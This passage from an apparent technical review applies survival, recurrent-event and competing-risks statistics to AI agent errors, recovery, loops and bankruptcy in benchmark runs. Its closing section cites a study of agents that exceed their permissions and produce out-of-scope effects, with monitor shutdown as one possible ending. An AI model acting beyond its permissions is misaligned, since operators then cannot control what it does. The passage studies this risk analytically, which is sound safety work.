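The Markov assumption allows neighbouring steps to depend on each other. Wang and colleagues cite results for an early coding agent on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. A three-state chain can reproduce that drop because a failed edit moves the run into the error state, but a model of independent steps can't. The chain no longer fits if the run is less likely to recover after a fifth failed edit in a row than after the first.

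The length of error episodes directly tests whether the chance of leaving the error state is the same at every step. If it is, most episodes are short and very long ones are extremely rare. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. They recorded a recovery at the first step where the observed state showed that the error, or the obstacle it had created, was gone. In the desktop benchmark, the median recovery took two steps and the longest took 78.

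Those two figures do not fit a constant probability of recovery. A median of two steps requires at least a 29% chance of leaving the error state at each step. The chance that any of the 600 timed recoveries would take 78 steps is then below one in a hundred million. So the chance of recovery must differ between errors, or fall as an error gets older, or both.

Pooled durations cannot separate these explanations, for the same reason that a falling hazard across tasks can come from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Helping the agent early saves runs that would otherwise fail if errors become harder to fix the longer they last, but it mainly saves time if some errors are hard from the start.

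In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the age of the error directly. They took failed runs of six computer-use agents, located the decision that caused each failure, and let the same agent continue from a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later. An agent counted as recovered if it completed the whole task in at least one of three attempts. Under the Markov assumption, the age of the error should make no difference.

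For the strongest agent, running on GPT 5.5, the number of steps since the error made little difference up to 20 steps. Its recovery rate stayed between 20% and 26%, then fell to 19% at 25 steps. For Kimi-K3, the rate fell from 23% at 20 steps to 9% at 25. Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agents see only their last 20 screenshots, so the screenshot of the original mistake drops out of view between those two points. If they are right, recovery would drop later for an agent that kept more screenshots. However, fewer runs were long enough for the later starting points, so the sample shrank from 602 states to 231, and the errors at different starting points may differ in difficulty as well as in age.

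The number of earlier errors may matter too. Duan and colleagues looked at errors that began after the agent had recovered from another error in the same run. Agents recovered from 76% of these later errors when both errors were of the same type, and from 48% when the types differed. They think that agents reuse what worked before. But errors of a type that agents correct easily are also more likely to appear in same-type pairs, because the first error had to end in recovery. The gap could therefore exist even if the agents had learned nothing.

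One error state may not be enough. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimated how a coding agent's chance of solving its task changed during 47 failed runs. They restored the computer's state after selected steps, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. In the three-state chain with success added, this chance can take only three values. With *r* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.02, they are 80% when the agent is sound, 67% when it is in error and zero after terminal failure. In a failed run with one error episode, the chance falls to zero in two drops, so the larger drop must account for at least half the loss.

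In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop did. Several error episodes in one run, or the small number of continuations from each point, could blur the pattern. The shrinking step budget also lowers an agent's chance of success, but when Shen and colleagues restored the full budget for ten of the runs, eight kept the same classification. The results suggest that errors come in degrees and that some get worse over several steps. They also support separating error from terminal failure, because the point after which the agent's chance of success stayed demonstrably below 15% came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

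Formal tests can help, but they detect only the kinds of memory they are designed to detect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state, and keeps the simpler chain unless the other fits well enough better to justify its extra parameters. This comparison would reveal a difference between new errors and those at least one step old, but it could easily miss a change that begins after 20 steps.

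Schmeller and colleagues instead add the number of earlier events, or the time at which a patient entered the current state, to a regression for the hazard. In the heart-failure trial, each earlier hospital stay was associated with a 24% higher hazard of another, so the Markov assumption failed. Their simulations show that such a test can miss a violation. When patients differed in frailty, the test based on the number of earlier stays detected the violation in all 1,000 simulated trials. But in a model that already had a separate state for each stay, the test based on entry time detected it in fewer than 100 of 1,000, not far above the 50 expected by chance. An agent's tasks differ in difficulty much as patients differ in frailty, so passing such a test is weak evidence that history does not matter.

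Schmeller and colleagues report that, if censoring is random, the Aalen–Johansen estimate of the probability of being in each state, counted from the start, remains valid without the Markov assumption. Estimates of the average time in a state and the average number of events also remain valid. This result qualifies an earlier claim in *Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality*, a study of COVID-19 patients, that the Aalen–Johansen estimator fundamentally depends on the assumption. In Schmeller and colleagues' simulations, the estimates became biased when the chance of censoring rose with the number of earlier moves between states. A harness that aborts agents after repeated errors would censor runs in a similar way.

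A forecast for a run already under way, such as one that has been in error since step 40, does need the assumption. An analyst can avoid the assumption by landmarking, which means restarting the estimate with only the runs that were in error at step 40, but this leaves fewer runs to learn from.

### Restarting the clock at each error

If it matters how long an error has lasted, the analyst can measure time from entry into the current state. *A Systematic Model Specification Procedure for an Illness-Death Model without Recovery* calls this the "clock-reset" approach, while the "clock-forward" approach measures time from the start of the study. In a semi-Markov model, probabilities depend on the time since entry into the current state. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) illustrates this with worn devices. A Markov model treats all degraded devices alike, while a semi-Markov model distinguishes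 newly degraded devices from those that have been running in that condition for a long time.

A small example shows how much the difference can matter. One agent follows the simple chain with *r* = 0.25. The other corrects 81% of its errors in the first step but has only a 1% chance of recovering at each later step. Both err with probability 0.03 when sound and fail for good with probability 0.05 at each step in error.

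| | Constant recovery | Recovery at once or hardly ever |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery probability in the first step of an error | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Recovery probability in each later step | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average length of an error episode | 3.3 steps | 3.3 steps |
| Errors that end in recovery | 83% | 83% |
| Mean steps to terminal failure | 220 | 220 |
| Runs that have not failed for good at step 100 | 64% | 66% |
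| Chance of recovery for an error that has survived its first step | 83% | 17% |
| Expected further steps in error at that point | 3.3 | 16.7 |

An analyst who divides the second agent's total recoveries by its total steps in error gets exactly 0.25, and so fits the simple chain. That chain gives the correct mean lifetime and number of episodes, and nearly the correct survival at step 100. The mistake is harmless for someone who only wants to know how many runs will fail.

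This is serious for someone watching a run that is still in error after the first step. Five out of six such runs will fail for good, after almost 17 more steps in error on average. The simple chain instead predicts that the agent will probably recover within a few steps, which makes waiting seem reasonable. Its forecast would be the same after 50 steps in error as after one.

Splitting the error state in two fixes the model in this example. A new error leads to recovery, terminal failure or an "old error" state, which has a lower recovery probability. The result is an ordinary Markov chain with four states. More generally, *Analysis of sojourn time distributions for semi-Markov models* (2022) treats a semi-Markov model as a Markov chain whose states also include the time spent so far in the current state. The fundamental matrix then applies as before, with one error state for each age of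 the error. The states could also reflect whether the agent has noticed the error, if the logs record that reliably.

Letting the probabilities depend on an error's age leaves fewer observations for estimating each one, especially for old errors, because most errors end early. Analysts therefore often assume that episode lengths follow a smooth curve. Some versions of the model also assume that an episode's length is unrelated to how it ends, a limitation that *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) acknowledges in its own approach. The second agent above would violate that assumption badly, since its short episodes nearly always end in recovery and its long ones usually end in failure. For agents, it is safer to estimate separately how the chances of recovery and of terminal failure change with an error's age.

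None of this helps if the observations stop too early. Suppose the harness aborts every run whose error lasts longer than one step, and the analyst treats those runs as censored. The second agent's logs would then cover only the first step of each error, in which it recovers 81% of the time. A simple chain with *r* = 0.81 gives a mean time to terminal failure of 593 steps, but without the abort rule the agent would last 220 on average. The same logs would contain no data for fitting a semi-Markov model to the later steps of an error.

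## How are repeated errors within one run analysed?

Analysts can use recurrent-event models to estimate how many errors a run accumulates, how quickly they occur, and whether early errors make later ones more likely. These models require only the time of each error, whereas multistate models also require the time of each recovery.

### Counting the errors in four runs

Suppose an agent manages a simulated vending machine in four runs, each planned for 20 days.

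| Run | Errors on days | How the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6 | bankrupt on day 8 |
| B | 4 | completes day 20 |
| C | none | completes day 20 |
| D | 10, 15 | completes day 20 |

For each run, the counting process N(t) is the number of errors up to and including day *t*. In run A, it is 0 until day 3, when it rises to 1. It rises to 2 on day 5 and to 3 on day 6, then stays at 3. The mean cumulative count μ(t) is the average of N(t) over all runs. The rate ρ(t) is the slope of μ(t), or the average number of new errors per run per day.

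The intensity is the expected number of new errors per unit of time, given everything that has happened in the run so far. The rate is the average of the intensity over all possible histories (Sun, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models*). On day 6, run A may have a much higher intensity than run C because it has already had two errors, but both runs have the same rate.

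A mean cumulative count can exceed 1, unlike a probability. Three of the four runs had at least one error, so the probability of any error is 75%, but there were six errors in total, an average of 1.5 per run. *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality*, a study of adult cancers, reports mean cumulative counts because a probability would include only the first time each person had a condition.

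The analyst must also decide when a new error begins. The agent that waited for Alex Turner gave the same answer 81 times, which could count as one error or 81. In the three-state model, only the start of an error episode counts as a new error, and a run can't start another episode until it has recovered. For simplicity, we assume that each error in the four runs lasted less than a day, so every operating run could err on any day.

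### Two averages from the same data

The Nelson–Aalen estimator, the standard way to estimate a mean cumulative count, divides each day's errors by the number of runs under observation that day and adds up the results. The total is 1.67 errors per run if the analyst treats run A's bankruptcy as censoring, and 1.5 if the analyst treats it as the end of the run.

| Day | Runs operating | Errors per operating run | Running total, bankruptcy as censoring | Share of runs not bankrupt | Running total, bankruptcy as an ending |
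|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 15 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 75% | 1.50 |

The totals differ after day 8. Treating run A as censored assumes that it continued unobserved. The estimator therefore adds the average number of later errors in the other three runs, two thirds of an error, to run A's count, which gives a mean of (6 + 2/3)/4 = 1.67 errors per run. This would be reasonable if the rest of run A's log had been lost. But run A went bankrupt, so 1.67 is the mean for a hypothetical world without bankruptcy, in which run A would have continued like the others. It is doubtful that run A would have done so even in that world, because it made three errors in eight days, while the other runs together made three in 60 days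 of operation.

The figure of 1.5 is the average number of errors that actually happen in a run planned for 20 days, given that some runs end early. To obtain it, the analyst multiplies each day's errors per operating run by the share of runs that have not yet failed for good. In continuous time, with S(u) for that share and λ(u) for the error rate among operating runs, Entrop, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Estimation of the Mean Number of Events*, write it as

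μ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ(u) du.

Cook and Lawless proposed this estimator and Ghosh and Lin worked out its statistical properties, so it often goes by the name Ghosh–Lin.

Here the result is six errors divided by four runs, because every run was observed until it ended. The estimator becomes useful when logs are incomplete. Suppose the log of run B breaks off on day 12. On day 15, one of the two runs still observed makes an error, and an estimated 75% of all runs are still operating. That day therefore adds 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375, which brings the total to 1.625 errors per run. Dividing the six recorded errors by four would still give 1.5, but that assumes run B made no errors in the missing eight days.

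Ignoring censoring makes the average number of events too low, and treating a terminal event as censoring makes it too high, as Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) show in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*. According to *Pseudo-Likelihood Regression for the Marginal Rate of Recurrent Events* (2026), a conclusion from a medical trial called COMPANION reversed when researchers accounted properly for terminal events.

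### What the regression models compare

An average does not explain why some runs have more errors than others. Suppose half the runs use a new harness. Let *x* be 1 for those runs and 0 for the rest. The main regression models all have the form

error rate = baseline rate × exp(βx).

If exp(β) is 0.8, the new harness reduces the error rate by 20%. The models differ in their baseline and in which runs they compare at the time of each error.

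The Andersen–Gill model uses the same baseline rate for every error in a run, and estimates how much the harness changes the rate of errors, whatever their order. The baseline can rise or fall over time, and a constant rate can hide such changes. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, the overall rate was 0.139 events per person-year, but it rose from 0.015 in the first ten years to 0.471 in the sixth decade. The model assumes that earlier errors affect later ones only through variables included in the regression. Ozga, Kieser and Rauch (2018), in *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints*, call this "a very strong assumption". The model is nevertheless popular, and *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data* found it in 152 of 301 medical papers.

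If the assumption fails, the six errors in the example are not six independent pieces of information, because three come from one run. A marginal rate model gives the same estimate of β but interprets it as an effect on the average rate, whatever the dependence between errors. It uses robust standard errors, which treat each run, rather than each error, as an independent observation. The difference can be large. Zhang and Hattori (2026) review a formula for this in *Event-Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials with Recurrent Events*. When the effect is small, the number of errors needed to detect it grows by a factor of about

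1 + θμ,

where μ is the average number of errors per run and θ measures how much the runs' underlying error rates vary. If θ is 1 and runs average two errors, a comparison of two harnesses needs three times as many errors as it would if all errors were independent.

The Prentice–Williams–Peterson models have a separate baseline for each error number, and they count a run as at risk of a second error only after it has made its first. They therefore estimate how the harness changes the rate of second errors among runs that have already erred once. The total-time version measures time from the start of the run, while the gap-time version restarts the clock at each error. Gap time is the natural choice for studying how long an agent works soundly after its most recent error.

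With separate baselines, few runs contribute to the estimates for later errors. In the example, only runs A and D make a second error, and only run A makes a third. Grant and Julious (2025), in *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials*, report a recommendation to leave out later events if too few participants reach them. Selection can also distort the comparison. If the new harness prevents most errors on easy tasks, the runs that reach a second error will mostly involve hard tasks, and the harness may look worse than it is.

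In the Wei–Lin–Weissfeld model, each run is at risk of its second and third errors from the start of the run, even before it has made a first. The model estimates how the harness changes the time from the start of a run to its *k*-th error, which could interest an operator who plans to stop any run after three errors. But a harness that only delays the first error also delays the second and third, so the model can show an effect on all three. In simulated trials by Ozga and colleagues, its estimates sometimes differed considerably from those of the other models, while Andersen–Gill and Prentice–Williams–Peterson gave similar results.

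The second error in run A, on day 5, shows how the comparisons differ.

| Model | Runs at risk when run A makes its second error |
|---|---|
| Andersen–Gill, marginal rate | A, B, C, D |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | A, B |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | A, B, D |
| Wei–Lin–Weissfeld, second error | A, B, C, D |

By day 5, only runs A and B had made exactly one error. The gap-time version also includes run D, because run A's second error came two days after its first, and run D went at least two days after its first error without a second.

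For most of these models, the analyst divides each run into rows that each end at an error, terminal failure or the end of observation. Run A has three rows that end in an error (days 0 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 6) and one that ends in bankruptcy (days 6 to 8).

### When terminal failure cuts the count short

An Andersen–Gill model that treats bankruptcy as censoring can still correctly describe how often errors occur while a run is operating. But it is a mistake to add up those rates to get the average number of errors per run. The error rate during operation and the average number of errors per run can rank agents differently. Suppose Agent X and Agent Y have constant rates of error and terminal failure.

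| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day of operation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Terminal failures per day of operation | 0 | 0.1 |
| Runs still operating after 20 days | 100% | 14% |
| Average errors per run | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average errors and terminal failures per run | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Agent Y makes errors at twice the rate but has fewer per run because most of its runs end early. The average of 1.7 is correct but would be a poor reason to choose Agent Y. Alligon and colleagues therefore advise showing the survival curve for terminal failure next to the mean count.

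The Ghosh–Lin regression model compares mean counts of this kind:

μ(t | x) = μ₀(t) exp(βx).

It requires no assumption about how errors depend on each other or how terminal failure depends on errors, as *The Ghosh-Lin and Fine-Gray models* (2026) points out. But it assumes that the ratio between the two groups' mean counts stays constant over time, and terminal failure often makes that ratio change. In the example, Agent Y has about 1.9 times as many errors as Agent X after one day and 0.86 times as many after 20 days. *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials* (2022) recommends checking this assumption and also fitting intensity models to understand what causes a difference. The paper also describes a variant by Mao and Lin that counts terminal failures together with the errors. This variant would rank Agent X first, as in the last row of the table,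 although counting a bankruptcy as one more error may understate its importance.

None of this shows whether the runs that err most are also the ones that fail permanently. If they are, the error rate can fall over time simply because those runs end. The four runs had four errors in the first 32 run-days, up to the bankruptcy on day 8, and two in the remaining 36, so the rate fell from 0.125 to 0.056 per run-day. But in runs B, C and D, the rate rose slightly, from 0.042 to 0.056.

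A joint frailty model addresses this by giving each run a hidden factor, its frailty. *Tutorial in Joint Modeling and Prediction* (2017) sets out a version with two factors, which average 1 over all runs:

error rate of run *i* = uᵢ × vᵢ × baseline error rate × exp(βx)

terminal failure rate of run *i* = uᵢ × baseline failure rate × exp(γx).

Other things being equal, a run with *u* = 2 has twice the average error rate and twice the average hazard of terminal failure. The factor *v* affects only errors. The model can estimate separate effects of the harness on errors (β) and on terminal failure (γ) for runs with the same frailty, as well as how strongly the two rates are linked.

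Frailty models often assume that errors and terminal failure are independent given the frailty, as does one model reviewed in *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022). This assumption is hard to accept for agents because errors can directly cause terminal failure. If a third bad purchase bankrupts an agent, a shared tendency to do badly doesn't fully explain the failure. The model in *Bayesian Semiparametric Joint Dynamic Model for Multitype Recurrent Events* (2025) lets past events change both the rate of later events and the hazard of the terminal event. In simulations, it recovered these effects well, but the frailty was harder to estimate, especially with small samples and strong dependence.

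### Does one error cause the next?

Errors may cluster in some runs for two reasons. In *event dependence*, an error makes the next one more likely, for example because the agent builds on a false belief. In *heterogeneity*, some runs have a higher error rate from start to finish, perhaps because their tasks are harder. Correcting an error quickly prevents later errors under event dependence but not under heterogeneity.

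The number of earlier errors can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose that no error ever affects another, but runs differ in their underlying rate. If those rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance φ, then a run with *n* errors so far has an expected rate, relative to the average, of

(1 + φn) / (1 + φμ(t)).

Sun and colleagues give this formula for the negative binomial model. With φ = 1 and an average of one error per run so far, a run without errors has half the average rate and a run with three errors has twice the average. This fourfold difference exists only because some runs were worse to begin with, but an analyst could easily conclude that the three errors had raised the risk.

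Differences between runs of AI agents are often ambiguous in this way. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked errors in 2,790 runs of deep-research agents. Errors appeared in 17.4% of annotated segments, or spans, in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones. The failed runs could have been more error-prone throughout, or early errors in them could have led to more. Simple correlations can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 coding runs and found that the familiar link between longer runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty.

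The conditional frailty model is meant to separate event dependence from heterogeneity by combining a gap-time Prentice–Williams–Peterson model with a frailty for each individual. Torá-Rocamora, Gimeno and colleagues (2013), in *Heterogeneity and event dependence in the analysis of sickness absence*, applied it to 59,647 periods of sick leave for mental and behavioural disorders in Catalonia. They estimated the rate at which self-employed people returned to work relative to employees. The ratio was 0.80 in a model with event dependence alone, 0.58 with heterogeneity alone and 0.71 with both. All three models estimated a slower return for self-employed people, but the size of the difference varied even though only about a tenth of the people in the registry had more than one absence.

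Grant and Julious warn that adding the number of earlier errors to an ordinary Andersen–Gill regression makes the result hard to interpret. That number is itself an outcome of the process under study, so if a new harness works by preventing first errors, holding it constant removes part of the harness's benefit from the estimate.

### Inserting errors into the history

Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing which runs contain errors, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made an error in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

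To find out whether errors caused further errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without this rule, one wrong total would have made every later answer wrong, so the errors would have been linked by definition.

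Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models lost less accuracy as the text grew, and the largest were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but even these became less accurate when the history contained errors. Because only the history changed between conditions, lasting differences between runs can't explain self-conditioning.

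The effect was absent in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model focus more on the task than on continuing the text. These models' context also excludes their earlier reasoning, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models that did not reason first, showing only the most recent turns helped. Instructing models that did reason first to check their earlier answers had mixed results. The checks took up space in the context and sometimes introduced new errors.

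It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. The models in the experiment had no tools, so their errors changed only the text. An agent that reasons before each step might ignore its earlier mistakes in the text but still have to work with a file it had damaged. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar process occurred in about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. These are estimates from descriptions of failed runs, and nobody reran the agents with the earlier errors removed.

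### Off-path calls in Toolathlon

Repeated runs of the same task offer another way to separate the two explanations. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed released runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark with 108 tasks in office, web and programming software. The 22 models had each attempted every task three times. Lee focused on the 515 combinations of model and task with at least one success and one failure.

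For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool was "off-canonical", or off-path. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The baseline was 18.1%. The estimate used 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compared calls only within the same run, which controls for anything that stays constant throughout a run. In short runs, this kind of comparison tends to understate such an effect slightly, so that bias is unlikely to explain the result.

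Conditions can still differ *within* a run. An agent may need an unusual tool for one part of a task and call it several times in a row, without the first call causing the others. An off-path call also may not be an error, because some successful runs use tools that most others don't need. Calls to the right tool with the wrong arguments are errors but count as on-path.

Lee interprets the result as "self-reinforcing" drift that builds up until the run fails. The effect was somewhat stronger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7). But if each call depends only on the one before it, a rise of 22.7 points is too small for deviations to keep building up. The effect would fall to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three, so one off-path call would lead to about 0.3 additional ones in total. Drift would build up over a long run only if the effect lasted longer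 than one call or grew with the number of deviations, and the regression tested neither.

Together, the two studies make the Andersen–Gill model's independence assumption doubtful for agents. Sinha and colleagues showed that errors can cause further errors, but they used a simple task and did not find the effect in every type of model. Lee found clustering in realistic tasks, but of unusual tool calls rather than errors.

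### Has anyone fitted a full model?

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fitted a recurrent-event model to the errors of AI agents, though one may exist. The hazard models of Bogdanov and colleagues cover only one event per run. Wang and colleagues recorded one main error episode per failed run and could add a second if it was causally independent, so their records leave out most errors that the agents corrected.

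*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) comes closer, since it reports problems with tool use per 100 steps across 1,350 runs. It also shows why later events matter. In its test of ToolPulse, a system that helps agents correct such problems while they work, 60 of the 80 events in which ToolPulse addressed repeated calls were followed by another episode of repetition later in the same task. However, a rate per 100 steps doesn't show whether episodes cluster in a few runs or account for runs that end early.

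The annotations in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* may already suit this analysis, because they locate errors throughout each run and include successful runs. An analyst could split each run into rows at each error and fit a conditional frailty model, with the task and the agent's model as explanatory variables. Several runs of each task by the same agent would help to distinguish errors that recur because the task is hard from errors caused by earlier ones.

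## How are different ways of breaking down kept apart?

Agents can fail permanently in different ways, and each may need its own remedy. An agent that manages a simulated vending machine can go bankrupt, or it can get stuck in a loop, as some agents did in Vending-Bench. If the operator shuts down a run as soon as the agent enters an endless loop, bankruptcy and looping are competing risks, which means that whichever happens first prevents the other.

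### Hazard and cumulative incidence

Each kind of ending has its own hazard, called its cause-specific hazard. For loops, this is the chance that a run still operating at the start of a day ends in a loop that day. In this example, the hazard is 0.02 every day for loops and 0.03 for bankruptcy.

The cumulative incidence of loops is the probability that a run has ended in a loop by a given day. Only operating runs can end, so each day adds the share of runs still operating times that day's hazard. With h_k(u) for the hazard of ending *k* on day *u*, and S(u − 1) for the share of runs still operating after the previous day,

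F_k(t) = S(0) × h_k(1) + S(1) × h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_k(t).

S depends on all the hazards together. Here 5% of operating runs end each day, so 2% of all runs end in a loop on day 1, 1.9% on day 2 (0.95 × 2%), and fewer on each later day. If the hazards are constant and add up to *h*, the sum simplifies to

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^t].

For loops by day 60, that is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) = 0.38.

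| | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a loop | 16% | 31% | 38% | 40% |
| Ended in bankruptcy | 24% | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| Still operating | 60% | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate for loops | 18% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate for bankruptcies | 26% | 60% | 84% | 100% |

By day 60, 62% of runs have not looped, but most of those have gone bankrupt. One minus a cumulative incidence is therefore not a survival probability, as *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out.

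With real logs, the analyst has to estimate the hazards. A competing-risks model is a multistate model with one starting state and several absorbing states, so the Aalen–Johansen estimator applies. Here it reduces to the same sum with estimated hazards.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs loop on day 1 and 20 go bankrupt. A server shutdown then cuts off a random half of the other 70. On day 2, 7 of the remaining 35 loop and 7 go bankrupt. The estimated incidence of loops is 0.10 + 0.70 × 7/35 = 24%, and that of bankruptcy is 34%, which leaves an estimated 42% still operating.

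### Treating bankruptcies as censoring

Analysts normally draw a survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is a running product. To apply it to loops alone, many analysts treat every bankruptcy as censoring. In the example, the estimator then multiplies the share of runs without a loop by 0.98 each day. The estimated probability of a loop by day 60 is therefore 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70%, almost twice the true 38%.

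Like the mean error count calculated by treating bankruptcy as censoring, this estimate describes what would happen if runs could not go bankrupt. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) explains that such an estimate overstates the real risk. Treating loops as censoring gives an estimate of 84% for bankruptcies. The two estimates add up to 154% of runs having ended by day 60.

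The size of the Kaplan–Meier overestimate depends on the order of events as well as their number. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) compares two hypothetical groups of 100 patients. In both, 30 patients relapse and 40 die without a relapse within six years, so the incidence of relapse is 30%. If all the deaths come first, 30 of the remaining 60 patients relapse, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 50%. If all the relapses come first, the estimate is 30%, which is correct. For agents, the overestimate of loops would be large if most bankruptcies happened early and most loops late.

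### What would happen if someone cured the loops?

Suppose a new harness prevents every loop and changes nothing else. The hazard of bankruptcy stays at 0.03, but 84% of runs now go bankrupt by day 60, up from 57%. Of the 38 runs in every 100 that used to end in a loop, about 27 now go bankrupt and 11 are still operating. The share of runs still operating therefore rises only from 5% to 16%.

This forecast is the Kaplan–Meier estimate for bankruptcies, which suits questions about what would happen if runs never looped. But it assumes that the two risks are independent, meaning that a run that ended in a loop would otherwise have been as likely to go bankrupt later as any other run still operating at that time. Logs can't confirm this, because they don't show when a looped run would have gone bankrupt. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the same assumption "untestable and unjustifiable"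 for patients.

Without the assumption, the data are consistent with any figure from 57% to 95%. The lower limit applies if none of the looping runs would have gone bankrupt by day 60, and the upper limit if all of them would have. A shared cause of loops and bankruptcies, such as a simulated market with few customers, would raise the figure above 84%. The figure would be below 84% if the agents most likely to loop were also the most careful with money. The cure might also change the hazard of bankruptcy, for example if the harness spends the agent's money on extra checks.

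Task difficulty is a likely shared cause. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a program may seem good at predicting which runs will fail partly because it recognises which tasks are hard. It addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same agent. This also makes the independence assumption more plausible, but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to run the agent with the new harness and count the bankruptcies.

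### Causes and predictions need different regressions

Two regression models can estimate how a harness affects loops. A cause-specific model estimates its effect on the hazard of loops among runs that are still operating, while the Fine–Gray model estimates its effect on the cumulative incidence of loops. The two estimates can differ because, if the harness reduces bankruptcies, more runs remain in which a loop can happen.

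| | Current harness | Harness P | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily hazard of loops | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Daily hazard of bankruptcy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Loops by day 60 | 38% | 56% | 20% |
| Bankruptcies by day 60 | 57% | 28% | 80% |
| Still operating at day 60 | 5% | 16% | 0.03% |

Harness P does not change the hazard of loops, but more runs end in a loop because fewer go bankrupt first. Harness Q makes loops more likely on any given day of operation, yet fewer runs end in one. According to *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, this kind of reversal led Fine and Gray to develop their model.

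For loops, the Fine–Gray model uses the subdistribution hazard,

λ(t) = −d log[1 − F(t)] / dt,

where F is the cumulative incidence of loops. In daily steps, it is the chance of a loop today among all runs that have not looped before, including the bankrupt ones. With the current harness, it falls from 2% on day 1 to about 0.16% on day 60, because ever more of the runs in the denominator are bankrupt, while the cause-specific hazard stays at 2%. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* reports that Fine and Gray themselves found it unnatural to keep such cases at risk. The model needs them because they lower the share of all runs that can still end in a loop.

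A developer looking for the cause of loops should therefore use the cause-specific model, which would correctly show that Harness P has no effect on them. An operator who wants to know how many runs will end in a loop needs the cumulative incidence, which the Fine–Gray model describes directly. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* gives the same advice for medical studies.

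The operator can also fit a cause-specific model for every ending and combine the hazards with the formula for F_k(t). The resulting probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but those from separate Fine–Gray models sometimes do, as *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023) notes.

More flexible models, including neural networks, predict a separate incidence curve for each case. The average of these curves should match the Aalen–Johansen estimate. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent models deviated from this estimate on cancer data, even though such models can rank patients by risk very well. An operator who plans to act on a predicted 38% should make the same comparison.

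### Completion, safe stopping and out-of-scope effects

Success also competes with failure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses this idea to study agents that exceed their permissions. Each run is a sequence of attempts. An attempt can end the run through approved completion, safe stopping, or an effect outside the scope that the operator allowed. Safe stopping means that the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, and then takes no further action. If a monitor can shut runs down, a shutdown is a fourth ending. If an attempt leads to none of these endings, the run continues, up to a fixed number of attempts.

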